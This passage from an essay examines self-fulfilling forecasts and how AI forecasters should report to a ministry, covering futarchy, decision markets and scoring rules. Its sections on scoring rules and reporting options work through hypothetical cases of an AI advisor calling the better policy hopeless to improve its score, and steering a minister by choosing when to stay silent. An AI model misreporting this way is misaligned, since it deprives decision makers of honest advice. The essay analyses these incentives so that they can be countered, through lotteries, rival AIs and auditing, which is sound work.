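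Moore's law is an earlier example of an industry forecasting its own choices. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. The American semiconductor industry went on to use the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could plan around the same dates. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't match the predicted pace.

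By Biggs's definition, this was closer to a convention than to a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the people involved understood what was happening. A firm that makes equipment for chip factories needs to know when its customers will want the next generation, and it can learn this from a shared forecast. But expectations alone weren't enough to make transistors smaller, and if the roadmaps had predicted a tenfold improvement every year, the industry would have missed the target however firmly everyone believed in it.

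Forecasts of powerful AI could coordinate people in the same way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that shared dates might help people plan safety research and regulation. But the chip makers all wanted better chips, while many people who read forecasts of dangerous AI want to prevent it. A forecast of danger could turn out wrong because it led governments to require precautions, as happened with the forecast of a Covid-19 wave. It could also persuade each developer to hurry, for fear that a less careful rival will build powerful AI first.

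### Probabilities of danger

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require independent tests of powerful AI systems. Its experts think there is a 5% chance of a serious accident within five years with the requirement and a 25% chance without it. A minister then tells a newspaper that the chance of an accident is 15%.

That number includes an unstated forecast of the government's own decision. By the formula that Spohn used, it implies a credence of (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5 that the government will require the tests. A reader would probably take 15% as a fact about the technology, when the government could change it to 5% by deciding to require the tests or to 25% by deciding not to.

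This is the main reason to worry that such probabilities make choices look inevitable. The minister is like the man who predicted that he would gamble away his money. A developer that gives a 15% chance that its own products will cause a disaster is open to the same criticism. The forecast may be accurate, but the developer could also act to lower the probability.

Some people who need the forecast can't affect the outcome. A hospital deciding whether to pay for backup systems has no say over testing rules. It needs the overall figure of 15%, because the two separate figures aren't enough for its decision. Without a published overall probability, the hospital would have to invent one, as the climate scientists had to. Even a large developer may control only part of the risk, because its rivals will make their own decisions. If stopping its work would lower the chance of a disaster only from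 15% to 13%, most of the risk it is forecasting depends on other people.

An overall number is also easier to challenge than a vague warning. If one expert says 15% and another says 2%, they can find out whether they disagree about the technology or about what governments will do.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for people who do have a choice, because a decision-maker learns little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether a particular action would change it. They would rather ask how the dates and risks differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. They also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence would remove one reason to exaggerate, and the experience of Norway and Sweden suggests that outsiders needn't be less accurate. But AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own progress,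 and outside forecasters would need access to it.

They also suggest that planners decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. This resembles a central bank publishing what it would do in each scenario. A government could tell developers something about its plans by announcing that it will require tests if a particular event happens, without having to forecast whether or when it will.

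Such an announcement is useful only if people believe it. A developer that says it will pause if a model proves dangerous could be making a Delphic forecast of what it would probably want to do, or an Odyssean promise to stop even if it no longer wanted to. By the time the model proves dangerous, a rival may be about to release a similar one, and the developer will be tempted to carry on, just as a central bank that promised to keep rates at zero is tempted to raise them early.

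## A ministry asks an AI about its policy: what the advisor should report

A government can now buy a forecast from an AI for a few dollars. The blog Astral Codex Ten asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7% and a list of 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

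Three similar answers could all be wrong, so tournaments are better evidence. According to Qian (2026), in *Nous*, an AI system called Mantic came 8th of about 550 entrants in the Metaculus forecasting tournament of summer 2025, and 4th in the autumn. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third. Astral Codex Ten concluded in mid-2026 that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to separate. AI forecasters were improving every month, so they are probably better now than when these comparisons were made. Qian says they are still weak at some things, such as predicting exactly when something will happen and reacting to late news.

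Much less is known about how governments use these systems. Astral Codex Ten expresses hope that officials will consult them and predicts that defence analysts will cite AI forecasts to support new fighter jets, but it gives no examples of a government choosing a policy this way. Tournament questions also mostly concern events that the forecasters can't influence, while a ministry wants to know about outcomes that depend on what it does next.

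### A correct forecast that doesn't help

Suppose a ministry is considering a subsidy for employers who hire young people. It will count the result as a success if youth unemployment is below 10% in two years. An AI estimates a 70% chance of success if the ministry adopts the subsidy and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the ministry will adopt it. Its overall forecast is

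0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67.

If the AI's estimates are right, 67% is the correct answer to "Will youth unemployment fall below 10%?" It doesn't help the minister decide, because she can't tell from it what the subsidy would achieve. The forecast would also be 67% if the chance of such a fall were 66% with the subsidy and 76% without it, in which case she should reject it. Like the 15% chance of an AI accident, the 67% mixes the effect of a policy with a guess about whether the government will adopt it.

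Astral Codex Ten similarly asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which its author's own movement was spending heavily to bring about. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The author was dismayed, but decided that the question was probably too unusual for these systems to answer well. Even if the forecasts were right, they wouldn't settle whether the campaign was worthwhile, because that depends on how much lower the chance would be without it.

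### Policies adopted in good times

The AI could improve its report by giving the minister the 70% and the 40% separately, but these are conditional forecasts, which treat her choice as evidence. Suppose the ministry is more likely to pay for a subsidy when the economy is strong, because it has more money then. The AI doesn't know how strong the economy will be, and it bases its estimates on the following possibilities.

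| Economy | Subsidy | Chance of this combination | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Adopted | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong | Not adopted | 2.5% | 70% |
| Weak | Adopted | 22.5% | 40% |
| Weak | Not adopted | 7.5% | 30% |

In either economy, the subsidy raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The conditional forecasts differ by thirty points because three quarters of the cases with a subsidy have a strong economy, compared with only a quarter of those without one. Since the economy has a 70% chance of being strong overall, the interventional forecasts are

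with the subsidy: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

without it: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If the minister thinks the subsidy must add at least twenty points to be worth its cost, she would adopt it based on the conditional forecasts but reject it based on the interventional ones.

The 70% is still right for an employer who knows only that the ministry has adopted the subsidy, as the 72% was for an outside observer of the insulation programmes. If the minister already knows that the economy is strong, she should compare 80% with 70%, so the AI should ideally give her separate forecasts for strong and weak economies.

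Astral Codex Ten describes how an AI forecaster could make this mistake when advising the Democratic Party on whom to nominate for president. The AI might predict the party would nominate the socialist Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. It could then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would be the stronger candidate in any given situation. After reading a draft of the article, FutureSearch added an option to ask for the causal forecast directly.

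### Two coins and a bronze bull

The same problem led to a dispute about decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government based on them, known as futarchy, in which voters would choose the goals and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to achieve them best. To assess the subsidy, the organisers might run two markets, one for a future with it and one for a future without it, each selling tickets that pay $1 if youth unemployment falls below 10%. Once the government had decided, the organisers would refund all bets in the market for the option it didn't choose.

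In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight argued that prices in these markets are conditional forecasts, while governments need interventional ones. Suppose traders think nuclear war is more likely if the American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They may think so partly because the declaration would reveal that the president is in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things too.

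Dynomight used an example about two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, which some people had hoped would solve it. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will toss whichever coin has the higher ticket price, pay $1 per ticket on it if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for tickets on B if they expect someone to find out which side B always lands on before the market closes.

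Suppose a trader pays 90 cents for a ticket on B. If B always lands heads, the ticket's price will rise, the organisers will toss B, and she will get $1. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse and she will get her 90 cents back. The ticket is worth 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × $0.90, or about 96 cents. Even if B had only a 20% chance of always landing heads, the ticket would be worth 92 cents, so a much worse coin could still have a high price.

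A user of the forecasting site Manifold tried this, with the truth about coin B due to come out a day before the market closed. The newsletter article *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon rose to about 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are misleading but says the problem is avoidable. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. By the time the Manifold market closed, the truth about B was known and the prices were right. Hanson recommends announcing the time of a decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, each possible decision time should have its own market, with waiting as one of the options.

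For a minister, though, the troublesome sequence is normal. She might get the AI's forecast in March, learn more about the economy in April and May, and decide in June. Hanson's advice still works quite well for her, because at $8 a time she can ask again just before she decides and tell the AI what she has learned. Her own motives can be evidence too, but she may find those harder to explain.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that markets would create the problem even without outside information. It imagines a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but traders might believe that a market would approve it only in good times. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times. Without the bull, the country meets its prosperity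 target 75% of the time in good times and 25% in bad times, and building it lowers each figure by five percentage points. The country then has a 60% chance of meeting the target if the market approves the bull and a 35% chance if it doesn't.

This is less convincing than the coin example. If approval always had the higher price, the market would approve the bull in bad times as well, and approval would no longer be a sign of good times. The article's answer is that each trader knows only a little about the economy, so traders can infer something about what the others know from the market's decision. That may be true during trading, but it is less clear that the effect would last until the final price. In the ministry's case, the way the ministry makes decisions links the subsidy to the economy, so the link doesn't depend on this argument.

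Making some decisions at random would break the link, but only if forecasts are based on those decisions alone. If a coin toss decided 5% of all proposals and the market decided the rest, the two figures for the bull would barely change, to 59% and 36%. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests looking at prices that apply only if a roll of the dice triggers a random decision. Those prices would reflect the decision's causal effect, because the roll doesn't depend on whether the economy is strong.

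*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this would let companies buy contracts. If bets counted only 1% of the time but officials usually followed the prices, a bad contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price. This is a serious problem for markets, but an AI advisor has no price for a contractor to push up. Both are limited, however, because random decisions work only for people who agree to make them, as a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* points out. For example, someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't get Apple to decide at random whether to sue.

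### Calling the better option hopeless

The minister can ask the AI for interventional forecasts instead of the forecasts that a betting market rewards. But she will see what happens under only one option, so the AI has the same incentive to misreport as the forecaster who advised the bank regulator.

Suppose the minister is choosing between scheme A, which has a 60% chance of success, and scheme B, which has a 10% chance. The AI knows these probabilities, and its developers score it by the squared error of its forecast for whichever scheme she chooses. If it reports honestly, she chooses A, and its expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance and reports B honestly, she chooses B, and its expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report improves the AI's score but lowers the minister's chance of success from 60% to 10%, and nobody discovers that it was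 false because she never tries A.

Hudson attributes the general result to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved it in 2010. If a decision maker always takes the option that looks best according to one expert's forecasts, no scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes alike can guarantee that she gets the best option.

An expert may also lie about one option to get paid for what she knows about another. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. An expert knows that solar's real chance is only one third, and the company will pay her for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing,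 because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays her for the correction.

### Choosing by lottery

Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can remove these incentives by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance. With two options, she can give the better-looking one a 95% chance and the other 5%. She then divides the expert's score by the chance of the option she drew, so the score counts for much more when she draws the unlikely option.

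The weights cancel out the lottery's odds, so the AI's expected penalty is the sum of its expected errors for the two schemes. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Claiming that A has a 5% chance raises A's expected error to 0.54 and the total to 0.63. The AI can still persuade the minister to favour B, but it no longer gains by doing so.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions are likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. But if every question might be marked, and the less likely ones are worth more points, students have a reason to work equally hard on all of them.

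With the lottery, the ministry would adopt policies as often in a weak economy as in a strong one, given the same forecasts. It could therefore also tell from the results whether the AI had confused the effect of a policy with the effect of a strong economy.

A ministry may still refuse to use the lottery, because one time in twenty it would have to adopt the scheme it thought was worse. This would lower its average chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. That might be acceptable in exchange for honest advice about job subsidies, but few ministers would accept a 5% chance of the worse response to a pandemic. The minister would also have to defend the result in parliament. If the AI expected her to ignore the lottery whenever it picked the worse-looking scheme, the AI could again call A hopeless without being caught.

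Making the lottery less risky causes other problems. If the unlikely scheme had a 1% chance, the AI's score would be multiplied by 100 whenever that scheme was chosen, and almost all the learning would depend on a few rare cases. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Hanson suggests a milder version, in which a government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. This is less harmful than adopting bad ideas at random, and it would show what happens without the rejected policies. But it would never test a policy that the AI had wrongly called hopeless.

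### Paying for success, or asking a rival

The ministry could avoid the lottery by asking the AI only to recommend a scheme and forecast its result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which rules make an expert honest about both the recommendation and the forecast.

One simple scoring rule gives the AI one point if the scheme it recommends succeeds and subtracts the squared error of its forecast. If a scheme's true chance of success is *q*, an honest forecast scores *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² on average, which is 0.36 for scheme A and 0.01 for scheme B. B's outcome is easier to predict, but the bonus for success outweighs that advantage, so the AI does best by recommending A and forecasting 60%.

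However, the ministry has to define success and put a value on it beforehand. If it forgot to subtract the cost of the youth employment subsidy, the AI would recommend the subsidy because it raises the chance of success from 58% to 68%, even though the minister doesn't think ten points are worth the money. The rule also gives the AI a stake in the result, which designs such as Scientist AI are meant to avoid. And the minister learns nothing about the alternative, so she can't weigh the recommendation herself.

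Hudson's method of scoring two AIs against each other gives the minister a forecast for each option and needs no lottery. Hudson also proves that she can average the two forecasts instead of trusting the more favourable one. She may find averaging easier to accept, because she probably won't want to ignore one advisor when the two disagree. A large lie about a rejected option is also risky for an AI, because its rival may be able to gain by making that option look attractive enough for her to choose.

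Even honest forecasts can mislead if "success" is defined too broadly. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of someone deciding whether to replace an old software system.

| Result | Value | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
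| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The new system has a 75% chance of at least meeting its target, compared with 70% for the old one. A decision maker who hears only these figures, and assumes that the two kinds of success are equally likely, as are the two kinds of failure, would value the new system at 7.75 and the old one at 7.40. Given the probabilities of all four outcomes, the decision maker would value the new system at 7.45, because its failures are usually serious, and the old one at 7.60.

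The AI can probably identify which details matter, but a single AI can't have a reliable incentive to include them, because the decision maker can't tell what it left out. Hudson and colleagues therefore let a second AI split the first one's categories further. Both score higher for simpler reports, but if the split changes the decision, the second AI gains and the first loses more than it could have gained by being brief. They prove that the first AI does best by giving the simplest set of categories for which no further detail would change the decision. They also tested the idea by having language models choose a few software tests, and those tests helped a weaker model judge which of two programs was better.

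This result assumes that both AIs have the same beliefs. A second AI with the same blind spot wouldn't reveal what the first had missed, and Spiro's finding that different models make similar errors suggests that shared blind spots could be common.

### The advisor's own act

The minister chooses a policy, but the AI also chooses what to report. If its report influences her decision, the youth unemployment it is forecasting depends partly on that report.

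The crowding-out thesis seems to apply to the AI too. If so, the AI can't have a credence about which report it will give while it is still comparing them. But it can have a probability for the outcome given each report, just as the diner could forecast a headache for each wine. For example, it could think that reporting 67% would lead to a 63% chance of success, and reporting 65% to a 65% chance. This is an inference, since Levi and Spohn wrote about people choosing what to do, not about AI advisors.

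Those probabilities are all the AI needs to choose a report. The thesis rules out an overall probability of success while the AI is still choosing between reports that would lead to different chances of success. The AI could have that probability once it had settled on a report. Likewise, the strong version of the thesis rules out the overall 67% for the minister while she is deciding, as it ruled out the 77% for the insulation programme.

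Someone who rejects the thesis, as Hájek does, can accept that both of them can have the overall forecast. That forecast still wouldn't help her choose, so the two sides can agree on what the AI should tell her. It is unclear whether current AI systems deliberate about their reports. A system that calculates a forecast without comparing the effects of different answers isn't making the kind of choice the thesis is about.

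### Six ways to answer the minister

The reporting rules are easiest to compare in the subsidy example. Suppose the advice is private and affects youth unemployment only through the minister's decision. The subsidy adds ten points in either economy, so the overall chance of success is 58% plus a tenth of the chance that she adopts it.

If she hears nothing, there is a 90% chance that she adopts the subsidy. If she hears a single number of 67%, the chance is 50%, and each point lower raises it by ten points because low numbers alarm her. She reacts to a range as she would to its midpoint. If she learns that the subsidy adds only ten points, she will probably reject it.

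| What the AI reports | What the minister hears | Chance she adopts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing | 90% | 67% |
| One self-consistent number | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| A forecast as if unread | 67% | 50% | 63% |
| One interventional forecast per option | 68% with, 58% without | 10% | 59% |
| A range | 58% to 68% | 90% | 67% |
| Per-option forecasts and the advice's expected effect | 68% with, 58% without; adoption falls from 90% to 10% | 10% | 59% |

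If the AI gives **no forecast**, the minister learns nothing, and the AI can still steer her by choosing when to stay silent. An AI that declined only when its forecast would turn her against the subsidy would be a biased advisor even if it never said anything false. The ministry could check for this by recording every request and comparing the refusals with a written rule for when the AI should decline.

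**One self-consistent number.** The 65% is correct after she hears it, but she learns nothing about what the subsidy does. Only one number is self-consistent in this example, so the AI has no discretion. If there were several, as for the start-up founder, the AI could choose between outcomes without being wrong. Over many forecasts of 65%, the ministry could check whether about 65% of the policies succeeded, but that wouldn't show whether the AI had chosen the outcome she would have wanted.

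**The AI could forecast as if she won't read the forecast.** She then learns what was likely before she asked. The AI has little discretion because the question has one answer, and the ministry could check its forecasts by withholding a few at random and scoring only those. But once she has read the 67% forecast, it is four points too high, and she doesn't learn from it what the subsidy would achieve.

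**One forecast per option.** This is the first report that tells her what her decision would change, and both numbers remain correct whatever she decides. The AI can still skew its forecast for an option she is going to reject, and it has some freedom in how it describes the options and their results. The ministry can use a lottery or a rival AI to discourage this, and can test the AI on past programmes that a government assigned at random, but it can't directly check what would have happened under the policy it didn't choose.

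If the AI reports **a range**, she learns that her decision changes the probability by at most ten percentage points, but not that the higher figure is the forecast with the subsidy. A written rule for setting the range, such as one of Heitzig's for credal sets, would leave the AI little discretion. Without one, the AI could choose a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong. Checking a range takes many similar cases, because one success or failure is compatible with both 58% and 68%.

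**Forecasts per option, with the advice's effect stated separately.** The minister learns what the subsidy would do and how the AI expects its advice to change her decision. Someone who read only the forecasts for each option wouldn't know that the advice makes adoption much less likely. The statement also gives people who don't control the decision, such as a job centre planning next year's staffing, the overall forecast they need, which is 59% here.

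The statement brings back some of the original problem, because the minister may react to a prediction about herself. She could resent it and adopt the subsidy to prove the AI wrong, or treat her decision as already made. Naito and Shirado's experiments suggest that some people change their choices when they think an AI has predicted them. The AI could avoid this by giving her only the forecasts for each option and sending its prediction about her to the ministry's auditors in a sealed file. The auditors would open it after she decided and, over many decisions, compare how the AI expected its advice to affect ministers' choices with what they chose. If an AI often changed decisions in ways it hadn't predicted, the auditors would have a reason to look more closely at its advice.

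The most useful reports in the table lead to the lowest chance of success. The minister rejects the subsidy because ten points aren't worth the money to her, and she can spend it on something better. A ministry that judged its AI by how often youth unemployment met the target would therefore prefer an AI that gave her no forecast. It should instead judge the AI by whether its forecasts for each option were accurate and helped her compare the options, although judging it this way takes much more work.

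### Private and public advice

These comparisons change if the ministry publishes the advice before it decides. Employers might read that success has only a 58% chance without the subsidy, expect a weak job market and hire fewer people. If this lowered the chance of success to 55%, the published forecast would be wrong even though it described a specific option. As with the bank's depositors, the AI would have to find a self-consistent forecast for each option.

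Publication can also change the minister's decision for reasons unrelated to the policy's merits. She may adopt a poor subsidy because newspapers would attack her for ignoring the higher number. According to Astral Codex Ten, people may accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a human expert, partly because they expect an AI to be less biased. Its author also doubts that politicians and the public would listen to good forecasts, since people often repeat false claims that any current AI could quickly correct.

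Private advice avoids most of these reactions but is easier to abuse. At $8 a forecast, an official could ask the question twenty slightly different ways and show the minister only the most convenient answer. Outsiders also couldn't check the AI's record or find out that a minister had ignored a warning.

The ministry could keep the forecasts for each option private until the minister decides, and then publish them with a record of every question that officials asked. Employers could still react to the forecast for the chosen policy, but the published forecasts could no longer affect the decision. A fixed publication timetable would stop the minister from releasing only the forecasts that supported her. She might still worry that publication would make her look foolish, but the same is true when she takes advice from her own officials.

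Private advice can also act like a published forecast if many governments ask the same AI. If the AI tells each of them that a recession is coming, they may all cut spending at once and help cause one. To forecast the result of one minister's policy accurately, the AI would have to estimate what it is telling other governments as well as how she will react.
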